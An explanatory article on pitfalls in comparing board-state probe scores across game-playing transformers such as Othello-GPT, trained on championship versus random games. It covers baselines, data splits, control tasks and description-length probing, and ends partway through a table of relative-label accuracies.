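# Pitfalls in comparing probe results across game models trained on human and synthetic games

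## Game models, training games and what a probe score depends on

A game model is a neural network trained to predict the next move, or the next character, in written records of board games. Researchers use these models as small stand-ins for language models. The text is a list of moves, the "world" behind it is the board, and a short program can compute the true board after any move. Researchers ask whether the network has formed its own representation of the board despite being given only the moves. They usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is on each square from the network's internal activations. They call such a representation a world model if the network's predictions depend on it.

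In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one Othello model on games between people and another on randomly generated games, and the second had better probe scores. Later work on chess and checkers made similar comparisons. A higher score could mean that a model's training games taught it more about the board, but it could also result from other differences between the models.

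### From a list of moves to a board

Two Othello players place discs on an 8×8 board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, two of each colour, and Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require a player to place a disc so that one or more opposing discs lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the discs caught this way. A disc never leaves its square. A player who cannot flip anything forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither side can move, sometimes with squares still empty.

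The sample game in those rules shows the difficulty within two moves. Square D4 starts white. Black plays C4, which traps D4 between two black discs and turns it black. White then plays C3, which traps D4 on the diagonal and turns it white again. D4 has now changed colour twice, but the record of the game, "C4, C3", doesn't mention it.

Li and colleagues trained their network, Othello-GPT, only on move records. GPT is a standard design for networks that predict text, and here the vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square outside the centre. The network starts with random weights and no information about which squares are adjacent. Given a partial game, it outputs a probability for each word being the next move. Training adjusts the weights to make the move that was actually played more probable.

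Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs on the board, which depend on the whole history of moves. There are far too many possible games to memorise, so a model that reliably predicts legal moves in new games has to compute the colours or something else that determines the legal moves. The second is a real possibility, because Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that, late in the game, Othello-GPT often arrives at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes recover the full board.

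A network can tell empty squares from occupied ones by checking which moves have appeared in the input, since a square that has been played on never becomes empty again. Working out the colour of the pieces is harder. Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that even working out whose turn it is can require knowing the board, because a forfeited turn leaves no mark in the input.

In chess and checkers, pieces move and captures remove them. The chess models in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) take standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") as input one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters. "Nf3" gives the square where a knight lands but not the square it came from. *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) uses the same approach for checkers, with 17 characters. Checkers uses only the 32 dark squares,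 and a piece captures by jumping over an opposing piece, which most official rules make compulsory when it is possible. In the sequence "1. 10-15 22-18 2. 15x22", the last move removes the piece on square 18, which a reader can only infer from the positions of squares 15 and 22.

### Three kinds of training games

Human games come from tournaments or online platforms. The players want to win, so they follow known openings, avoid obvious blunders and reach a narrow range of positions.

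In random legal play, a program picks each move at random from the legal ones, and neither side tries to win. Li and colleagues describe their random set as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, which are complete games. Such sampling differs from picking each move uniformly, because it would favour moves that leave many continuations open. Nanda and colleagues, who used the same model, describe the moves as uniformly chosen, and Garg also treats uniformly random legal play as the distribution behind the training data.

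Engine games come from programs that search for strong moves. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Karvonen (2024) had the chess engine Stockfish play 5 million games against itself. White played at a rating of 3200 on the Elo scale of playing strength, and Black played at ratings from 1300 to 3200.

| Work | Game | Human games | Synthetic games | Source of the synthetic games |
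|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Othello | 140,526, of which 80% for training | 20 million for training | random legal play |
| Karvonen | chess | 16 million | 5 million | chess engine |
| Joshi and colleagues | checkers | 22,607 | 16 million | random legal play |

(Karvonen's paper and the checkers paper both put the random Othello set at 16 million games. The figure in the table is the one from the people who made it.)

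All three works call their machine-made games "synthetic", but the term covers both engine games and random games. Engine games are far closer to human games than to random ones, because the players choose moves for a purpose. The prediction task also differs. If a program picks uniformly among ten legal moves, the best prediction gives each of the ten a probability of 10% and every other square zero. Every legal move a model misses increases its loss, so accurate prediction requires exact information about which moves are legal. In human and engine games, the best prediction puts most of its weight on a few sensible moves, and misjudging the legality of a move that no competent player would make adds little to the loss. However, tracking things that random games lack, such as the strength of the players, can improve predictions of purposeful games. The shared label is therefore not enough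 reason to apply a finding about random games to engine games.

### Probes and their scores

After each layer, a game model holds a list of numbers, its activations, for every point in the record. In the Othello, chess and checkers models above the list has 512 entries. Call it x. A linear probe for one Othello square computes

softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of weights with one set of 512 for each possible answer. Multiplying by W gives one number per answer, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and softmax turns these into probabilities: p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)), and likewise for the other two. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for black, white and empty become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the probe answers "black". A full board needs 64 such probes, or 98,304 weights per layer. Karvonen's chess probes choose among 13 answers per square, six kinds of piece for each side plus blank. A nonlinear probe puts a hidden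 layer in between: softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

To train a probe, the researcher freezes the game model, runs it on recorded games, computes the true boards with a program and fits W so that the right answers become probable. The score is the share of squares that the probe gets right on positions outside its training set. (Li and colleagues report the opposite, the share it gets wrong.)

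A probe's score depends partly on how the researcher divides the data into training and test sets. Karvonen trained chess probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, and Nanda and colleagues also tested on separate games. Li and colleagues split individual pairs of activations and square contents at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Two positions one move apart in the same game can therefore end up in different sets, which makes the test easier.

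No probe score starts from zero. Take an Othello game after 30 moves. The board holds the 4 starting discs and 30 more, which leaves 30 of the 64 squares empty. Someone who ignores the model and always answers "empty" is right on 30/64 of the squares, or 46.9%. Averages over many games come out close to this. Garg finds 46% on positions from 1,000 random games, and Li and colleagues give an error rate of 52.95% for the same guess, which means about 47% correct. (A footnote in their paper calls 47% the error rate, but the arithmetic shows that it is the accuracy.)

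This constant-guess baseline depends on the positions in the test. In Othello it is 78% after 10 moves and 16% after 50. In chess it starts at 50%, because 32 of the 64 squares are empty, and in checkers it starts at 25% of the playable squares. It rises with every capture in both games. A test with many late positions therefore lowers the baseline in Othello and raises it in chess and checkers.

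A second baseline, the untrained-model baseline, measures how much the probe can extract when the model has learned nothing. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to a network of the same design whose weights are still at their random starting values. The score is usually well above that of the constant guess, because a random network still passes on a scrambled copy of its input, and the probe can unscramble part of it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports the same result in language research, where even random features carried a good deal of the information that researchers probed for.

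The baseline also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained Othello network scores 34 to 37%, below the constant guess. A well-fitted probe that can give a constant answer should do at least as well as that answer, so the low score probably comes from how the probe was built or fitted. Comparing a trained model's score with an untrained baseline is only useful if the probe, labels and test games are the same for both.

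### Six parts of a score

Belinkov writes probe performance as a function of four things: the probe, the model, the data that trained the model and the data for the probe. For game models it helps to divide these differently:

score = F(model, layer, labels, probe type, probe-training games, test games)

The model's own training games enter through the model. A claim that human or synthetic games teach the board better is a claim about this first part, and a fair comparison holds the other five fixed. Each of the five can shift the score without any change in the training games:

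- Layer: networks build up the board over several layers, so the same layer number can catch one model at its best and another too early.
- Labels: colour labels (black, white, empty) and relative labels (mine, theirs, empty, from the side of the player to move) ask for different information, and a model may hold one in a more readable form than the other.
- Probe type: a nonlinear probe can do part of the computation itself, a risk that researchers measure with control tasks, which only the probe can learn.
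- Probe-training games: a probe with more games, or more varied ones, fits better whatever the model contains.
- Test games: some games lead to boards that are easier to guess, and so to a higher floor, the accuracy that simple facts about the moves allow without any model.

Keeping the probe "fixed" across two models means using the same type of probe and fitting it the same way. Researchers can't reuse one model's probe weights on the other because the two networks arrange their activations differently. They often choose the layer by a fixed rule, such as taking each model's best layer, rather than using the same layer number for both.

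The games for the probe cause the most trouble, because the natural choice changes them together with the model. In own-data testing, the researcher scores each model's probe on games like that model's training games. Common testing scores all the probes on the same games. Write F(R, r) for the score of a model trained on random games with random games for its probe, and F(H, h) for a model trained on human games with human games for its probe. Then

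F(R, r) − F(H, h) = [F(R, r) − F(H, r)] + [F(H, r) − F(H, h)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same games. The second compares one model's results on different games, so it cannot show which model is better. Testing each model on its own kind of games gives only the sum of the two brackets. Testing both models on random games isolates the first bracket, but it puts the model trained on human games at a disadvantage, because random games are unlike anything in its training. Testing both on human games puts the other model at a disadvantage instead, and the ranking may change. A researcher has to run both tests to find out whether it does.

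Even with all five parts fixed, the two models can differ in more than the source of their games. A larger network has more room to compute and store the board. A larger collection of games contains more positions, and human collections are often small because the number of recorded games is limited. The number of training steps also matters. A model whose training stops early may not have finished learning the board, and the same number of steps repeats a small collection many more times than a large one.

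## Othello-GPT: championship games against random games

Li and colleagues used the same network design for their championship Othello model, which was trained on human games from two online archives, and their random-games model. Each network has 8 layers, and each layer has 8 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of the random-games model, reports that it has 25.3 million weights.

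The two archives held 7,605 and 132,921 games. Li and colleagues mixed them and set aside a fifth for validation, which left about 112,400 games for training. The random-games model trained on 20 million, about 178 times as many. At roughly 60 moves a game, that is fewer than 7 million moves for the championship model and about 1.2 billion for the random-games model.

### How often the models predict illegal moves

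Before fitting any probes, Li and colleagues measured how often each model's most probable next move was illegal, at every step of the games in a validation set. The rate was 5.17% for the championship model, 0.01% for the random-games model and 93.29% for an untrained network. That is about three illegal predictions per full-length game for the championship model and fewer than one per hundred games for the random-games model. They presumably tested each model on held-out games of its own kind, since each collection has its own validation set.

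The championship model's error rate of 5% is far higher than a large network's on random games. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang trained several smaller networks on random legal play. The smallest had one layer and one attention head, and about 95% of its predicted moves were legal. The championship model has eight layers and reaches a similar rate, though on different games and with far less training data.

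Memorisation can't explain the success of the random-games model. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games after removing every game that opens with C4, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the network's error rate was only 0.02% on games outside its training data. They report no such check for human games, where it would matter more because strong players repeat openings. Many early positions in the championship model's validation games may also have appeared in its training games.

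### Probe errors by layer

Li and colleagues then fitted linear and nonlinear probes after each of the eight layers, using colour labels. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe misclassified. The gap is the championship model's error minus the random-games model's error, in percentage points.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, random games | **Linear, gap** | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, random games | **Nonlinear, gap** |
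|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 2.3 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 3.3 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 2.5 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 2.1 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 1.6 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
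| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 1.2 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

The random-games model has the lower error in all sixteen comparisons, whichever layer or probe is used, but the size of the gap depends on both. With nonlinear probes, the gap is 1.5 points at layer 1 and 9.7 at layer 7. The championship model's error is lowest at layer 4, at 9.4%, and then rises, while the random-games model's error keeps falling until layer 7, where it reaches 1.7%. A comparison at layer 4 alone would give a gap of 6.0 points.

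Comparing each model at its best layer gives a gap of 7.7 points. This is the better rule because the two networks peak at different layers. A comparison at layer 7 counts an extra 2 points against the championship model for information that a probe could still read at layer 4. It is unclear why that information fades. The later layers may mainly select among sensible moves and discard details that no longer affect the choice. The random-games model shows a similar rise in error at its last layer.

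With linear probes, the gap between the two networks' best layers is 3.2 points. The gap at matching layers is widest at layers 2 and 3 and shrinks to 1.2 points by layer 8. At layer 7 it is 1.6 points, compared with 9.7 with nonlinear probes. Much of the linear probes' weakness comes from using colour labels, which match the random-games model's representation of the board less closely than relative labels do.

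At its best layer, the nonlinear probe misclassifies about 6 of the 64 squares on the championship model, 1 on the random-games model and 16 on the untrained network. Most of these mistakes are probably about the colour of discs, because Nanda and colleagues found that a probe on the random-games model could already tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. If the probe finds empty squares as easily on the championship model, it misclassifies roughly one disc in six there, since an average board has about 34 discs.

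The championship model is still much closer to the random-games model than to the untrained network, so the results of Li and colleagues don't show that training on human games leaves a model without a representation of the board. The championship model's best nonlinear probe makes 63% fewer errors than the untrained network's (9.4% against 25.4%), and the random-games model's makes 93% fewer. Li and colleagues also plotted the probes' weights so that each square of the board became a point in space, and the points formed a clearer grid for both trained models than for the untrained network.

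Some retellings state the contrast more strongly. The post *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, on an AI alignment research forum, says that a network trained on skilled play "seems to have a much worse world model". A reader who quotes this remark in a comment suggests training a network on legal moves first, then freezing it and adding new layers that learn to play well. That proposal would make sense if the gap arose because the championship players were trying to win, but the championship model also had 178 times fewer games to learn from.

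Probe accuracy also depends on how recently a square changed. Li and colleagues sorted the squares in their validation data by the number of moves since each one last changed. With a medium-sized nonlinear probe, accuracy rose for a while after a change, then fell for squares that had stayed the same for a long time. They take this to mean that the network needs time to register a flip and later starts to lose the information. The same network would therefore score worse on a collection of games with many recent flips, so it is important to know which games the probes used.

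### Which games did the probes use?

Li and colleagues describe how they divided the probe data into training and validation sets, but they don't say which games the data came from. They had two collections of games, so they could have used random games for both models, human games for both, or the kind each model was trained on.

The probes were probably tested on a common set of games, because the paper's tables have a single row for the untrained network and its main text gives one error rate, 52.95%, for always guessing "empty". (The 47% in the footnote is the accuracy of the same guess, mislabelled as an error rate.) Testing each probe on its own collection would call for two of each baseline. This isn't proof, since the researchers may have computed the baselines once and reused them. The 52.95% figure doesn't show which collection they used, because any set of games that mostly run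 until the board is full gives nearly the same number.

A second clue comes from the instructions for their code, which are reproduced in *othello-gpt-probing*, a public copy of their repository. To train a nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units on layer 6 of the championship model, the user adds the options "--layer 6 --twolayer --mid_dim 64 --championship". The last option selects the network, and the instructions show no separate option for the probe's games. This is consistent with every probe using the same games, but the last option could also switch the games along with the network. Only checking which data the probe-training script loads would settle the question.

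Nanda and colleagues probed the released random-games model and trained their own linear probes on 3.5 million games. These must have been random games, because the championship collection contains only about 1/25 as many human games. In their table, the best nonlinear probe with colour labels is right on 98.7% of squares, and Li and colleagues report 98.3% for the same network. Such close agreement would be expected if both groups tested the network on random games, although it might score just as well on human ones.

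Together, these clues suggest that both models were tested on random games. If so, the 7.7-point gap is between two networks tested on identical boards, F(R, r) − F(H, r) in the previous section's notation, and the untrained baseline applies to both. But testing on random games puts the championship model at a disadvantage, so its 9.4% error would probably overstate how badly it tracks the board in human games. The result would also be fairly impressive, since the model was trained only on championship games and a probe could still recover about nine squares in ten after a series of random moves.

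Under own-data testing, the 7.7 points would mix a difference between networks with a difference between boards. The networks would differ by more than 7.7 points if the boards in human games are easier to guess, and by less if they are harder. The single row for the untrained network would also come from only one of the collections, making it an unreliable baseline for the other. The championship model's probes would have had at most 140,526 training games, but this probably matters little, at least for linear probes, because those of Nanda and colleagues converged after about 100,000 training samples.

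The clues give the least support to the possibility that both models were tested on human games. If they were, the result would be more striking, because the random-games model would have beaten the championship model on the kind of positions that only the championship model had trained on. The same table of errors can therefore understate or overstate the championship model's knowledge of the board, depending on which games each model was tested on, a detail missing from the paper.

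### A hundred probes, but how many game models?

Li and colleagues repeated their probe experiment 100 times with different random seeds, which fix a program's random choices, such as a probe's starting weights. The standard deviations of the error rates were between 0.03 and 0.10 percentage points. Even the smallest gap in the table, 1.2 points, is about twelve times the spread expected in a difference between two such scores, so chance variation in fitting the probes can't explain the ranking.

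But this says little about luck in training the game models. A network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the games also depend on chance, and two networks trained on the same games can end up with somewhat different representations. The observed gap has three parts:

observed gap = effect of the training data + chance in training the two networks + chance in fitting the probes

The 100 repeats measure the third part. To measure the second, the researchers would have had to train each game model many times. They describe the exercise as a check on the randomness of the probe scores and mention no retraining. A hundred repeats would have meant 200 trained networks, and their instructions call for eight graphics processors in the default training set-up. They almost certainly refitted only the probes, which leaves one championship model and one random-games model in the comparison.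 (The network trained without the C4 opening was a third, but they give only its rate of illegal moves.)

For random games, there is some evidence from outside the paper. Probe accuracies for two separately trained networks of the same design agree to within about a percentage point, even though different people fitted the probes. Chiu and colleagues trained one of these networks on the random games that Li and colleagues had released, and fitted linear probes on more than a million games. With colour labels, their probes were right on 74.9 to 75.8% of squares, depending on the layer. Nanda and colleagues report at most 75.0% for the original network with the same labels. With relative labels, the two networks reach 99.5% and 99.6%.

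Li and colleagues report 79.6% for their best linear probe on the random-games model, 4.6 points above the figure that Nanda and colleagues give for the same network and labels. The difference must therefore come from the probe, its games or how the researchers fitted it. It is larger than the 3.2-point gap in linear probe scores between the championship and random-games models, so comparing linear scores from different papers could create or hide a gap of that size. Comparing the two models within one paper is safer, provided that the researchers treated both alike.

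The championship model has no such second copy. Nanda and colleagues and *From States to Dynamics* both analyse the random-games model, and Chiu and colleagues retrained only on random games. Results from random games may not carry over to the championship model, which has nearly four weights for every recorded move and so could depend more on its initial weights and on when training stops. Chance in training seems unlikely to explain the entire nonlinear gap, because it would have to shift the scores by 7.7 points, far more than the difference between the two random-games networks. The linear gap is smaller, so chance is harder to rule out there. Estimating a margin of error for either gap would require training a few more championship models.

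### Does the championship model use its board?

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's predictions. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. They take a partial game with board B and choose one square to change, which gives a new board B′. They then adjust the activations x in small steps until the probe reads them as B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed. The edit starts at layer 4 and continues in every later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. If the network relies on this representation, the moves it predicts should be legal on B′.

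The error for each edit is the number of illegal moves among the model's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, B′. Over 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Over 1,000 boards that legal play can't reach, and that therefore could never occur in training, it was 0.06 compared with 2.59. The predictions followed the edited board almost completely in both cases.

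These figures appear to come from the random-games model alone. Li and colleagues name that model in the caption of their worked example and in their discussion of alternative measures, and they give no corresponding numbers for the championship model. Their released code lets the user choose which network to edit, so a technical limit doesn't explain the missing test. The scoring method would have suited the championship model poorly, though, because it assumes that a model ranks all legal moves above all illegal ones. Training on random games encourages this ranking, but training on human games does so only weakly, so the championship model would make errors under this method even before anyone edited its board.

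The evidence for the championship model consists of saliency maps, which Li and colleagues made for both networks. They take the model's most probable move, edit the squares of the board one at a time, and record how far that move's probability falls. The map shows squares with a large fall in red. Suppose the predicted move would trap a white disc between two black ones. Changing the white disc to black makes the move illegal, so that square should be red, and so should the square with the black disc at the far end.

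In almost all maps of the random-games model, the squares that make the move legal have high values and the rest have low ones. When a move flips discs along two lines, however, squares that contribute to legality can appear unimportant, because changing one line leaves the move legal through the other. On the maps of the championship model, the squares that matter for legality usually have high values too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the players trying to win, since a good move depends on features of the whole board. They add in a caption that this model learns to make strategically good moves "rather than learning rules", but that contrast is too sharp, because the model's first choice is legal about 95% of the time.

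The wider spread could also come partly from the editing method. Each edit relies on the probe, and from layer 4 onwards the probe misclassifies 9.4 to 12.4% of squares on the championship model, compared with 1.7 to 4.6% on the random-games model. An edit made with a less accurate probe may disturb other information along with the chosen square, and then almost any edit would lower the probability of the predicted move. Changing the championship model's activations by the same amount in arbitrary directions would test this. If that lowered the probability about as much as editing squares far from the move does, those squares' high values would be weak evidence about strategy.

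## Probe capacity, control tasks and the choice of labels

Adding a hidden layer to the probe lowers the best Othello error by about 14 points on the championship model and 19 on the random-games model, but by only 1.3 on the untrained network. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of units in the hidden layer, which they attributed to larger probes capturing more of the information in the network. But a larger probe can also compute more of the board itself. In that case, the score no longer describes the game model alone, and a comparison of two models may reflect how much the probe has to compute for each.

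### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure what a probe can learn without help from the model. Their main test was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. They then made a control task from the same sentences. For each distinct word they drew a tag at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned these tags from its training text. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

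selectivity = real-task accuracy − control-task accuracy

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with probes fitted on about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

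The large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that commonly used probes were larger than necessary. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, did not reliably help.

In their second, harder task, the probe had to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3% but lowered selectivity from 6.6 to −0.7. They accept that a nonlinear probe can be the right choice when a simpler one can't extract the information. Othello looks more like this second task, since the hidden layer makes a large difference on both trained models.

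Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. A linear probe predicts real tags more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity is higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag. A board probe could use a similar shortcut if a game model keeps its recent moves in an easily readable form.

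### A control task for Othello

The following control task is an illustration, not a published experiment. Each combination of the 60 possible last moves and the 64 squares gets a fixed label of "black", "white" or "empty", chosen at random with equal probability, for a total of 3,840 labels. For example, A1 might be labelled "white" whenever the last move was D3, whatever is really on the square. To predict these labels, the probe for A1 has to identify the last move and memorise the label for each of the 60 moves.

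This version would be too easy. A linear probe has 512 weights for each answer, and if the activations point in a separate direction for each of the 60 moves, it can fit any labels assigned to them. Any reasonable collection of games also includes all 60 moves. Control accuracy could come close to 100% for both linear and nonlinear probes. Selectivity would then be near zero or negative for both, so it wouldn't help in choosing between them.

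The task becomes harder if each label depends on the whole sequence of moves so far. But then the choice of games matters. Hewitt and Liang point out that the highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. For the board, let s be the share of test positions whose exact move sequence also occurs in the probe's training games. With three equally likely labels,

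highest control accuracy = s + (1 − s)/3

Strong players repeat openings, so s can be high for early positions in human games. In random games, most sequences soon become unique. Suppose, as an invented example, that s is 60% for a set of early positions from human games and 1% for the same stage of random games. The highest possible control accuracies are then 73.3% and 34.0%. If real-task accuracy is 95% for both models and each control probe reaches its maximum, selectivity is 21.7 points for the model tested on human games and 61.0 for the other. The repeated openings alone produce this gap of 39 points, even though the probes recover the board equally well from both models.

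Real probes may not reach these maxima. A linear probe with 512 weights per answer is guaranteed to fit arbitrary labels for at most about 512 sequences. That limit would restrict memorisation less on human games, because a few hundred popular openings can cover a large share of the early positions. The championship model might make memorising easier still if repeated training on the same openings gave them distinctive activations. Nanda and colleagues suspect some memorisation even in the random-games model. In the first few moves of a game, it sometimes computes both the board and the legal moves in its first layer, and they note that Othello has a limited number of openings.

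Using the same games for both models would make s equal. A researcher could also leave out the early positions, since few long sequences repeat exactly.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, even when the data are identical. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A nonlinear probe scored 69.6% on the trained network and 45.7% on the random one, and a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%. If the control task measured only what the probe can learn, each probe should have scored about the same on both networks.

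The change can also go the other way. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in Hewitt and Liang's results gives control-task scores for linear probes of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on an untrained network that processed ELMo's trained word representations. The last score may be high because those representations still identify each word. Li, Cotterell and Sachan, by contrast, reset all of GPT-2's weights.

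For two game models tested on the same games, this means

gap in selectivity = gap in real-task accuracy − gap in control-task accuracy

The last term depends on how easily a probe can recover past moves from each network. Suppose one network discards the details of old moves once it has computed their effect on the board, while the other keeps them. The first will have higher selectivity even if both represent the board equally well. It would be safer to use a control task to choose a probe size, apply that size to both models, and report real and control accuracy separately.

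Differences in network width, the number of activations in each layer, can also favour one model. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) advise comparing representations of the same width where possible, because narrower ones may reach their highest accuracy with a simpler probe. A researcher who tries only small probes could then mistake the narrower model for the better one. Ferreira and colleagues don't report an experiment measuring the size of this effect, but they recommend checking that a ranking holds over a range of probe sizes. A wider network also needs more data to fit its probe, since a linear Othello probe has 1,536 weights per square on a network of width 512 and 3,072 on one of width 1,024. Width can't explain the gap between the championship and random-games models, because both have 512 activations per layer.

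### The case for a stronger probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount that the activations R reveal about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

For a board, H(T) is the average uncertainty about a square, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss never overstates the information in the activations. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so using a deliberately weak one understates that information. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation contains the structure or the probe has merely learned the task.

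They also object to control tasks themselves. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selecting probes for high selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. The objection partly applies to Othello. A network that has memorised which board follows from a popular opening has correct information about that board, though it may fail once the players leave the opening.

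However, Pimentel and colleagues follow their definition to an uncomfortable conclusion. If every different input produces different activations, even by a tiny amount, a perfect probe can recover the input and work everything out from there. In Othello the moves determine the board completely. A perfect probe could therefore reconstruct the game and score 100% on the championship model, the random-games model and an untrained network. For two models tested on the same games, the true information would be equal, and any measured difference would come from the probes:

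estimated information (random) − estimated information (championship) = probe shortfall (championship) − probe shortfall (random)

Here, "shortfall" is the number of bits by which the probe's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. A comparison between game models is then about how easily a limited probe can extract the board. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers have ease of extraction in mind when they choose simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues consider it hard to define, and certainly harder than counting a probe's layers.

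In their own experiments, they compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context, on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. In theory, BERT should never contain less information about the tags than fastText, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages. They attribute this to fitting the probes on limited data. An imperfect probe can therefore rank two representations in the wrong order.

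The Othello probes are far from perfect, so they can still distinguish between models. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helps on the untrained network, so the extra layer can't reconstruct much of a game from scrambled moves. It helps far more on the trained networks, and that improvement must depend on something they learned.

The two sides of this debate disagree less than it seems. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and the information measure of Pimentel and colleagues have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, a loss that takes the probe's confidence into account. In its English experiments, selectivity in accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the information measure and 0.13 with selectivity in cross-entropy. The choice between accuracy and loss can therefore matter as much as the choice between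 the two criteria.

### Measuring how easily a probe learns

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. They imagine that one person has both the activations and the correct labels, and must send the labels to a second person who has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits this takes. If the activations have a simple relationship with the labels, a probe can learn it early and compress most of the message.

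In the online version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without compression. Both people then fit the same probe to that block and use it to encode the next one, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

Sending the state of one Othello square without compression takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and a whole board takes about 101. If the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, each square takes 0.15 bits. Two probes might both reach 95% accuracy, one after training on 1,000 games and the other after 50,000. Their game models would look equal by accuracy alone, but sending the labels would take a much longer message with the second.

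Voita and Titov tested this on the control task of Hewitt and Liang. In ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word representations without context, a large nonlinear probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, but the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The description-length ranking of ELMo's two upper layers also stayed the same across random seeds, while the accuracy ranking changed.

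Li and colleagues reported only error rates for their Othello probes, so the paper doesn't show whether the board is also quicker to learn from the random-games model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses online code lengths, averaging them over ten random reorderings of the data. Even with this method, a fair comparison requires the same set of games for both models, because boards that are easy to guess need fewer bits whatever the model.

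### Colour labels and relative labels

A probe of any size can only test for what its labels describe. Li and colleagues used colour labels. When Nanda and colleagues switched to relative labels, a linear probe was enough. The table gives their accuracies for the random-games model, with their layer numbering.

| Layer | Linear, colour labels (%) | Nonlinear, colour labels (%) | Linear, relative labels (%) |
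|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

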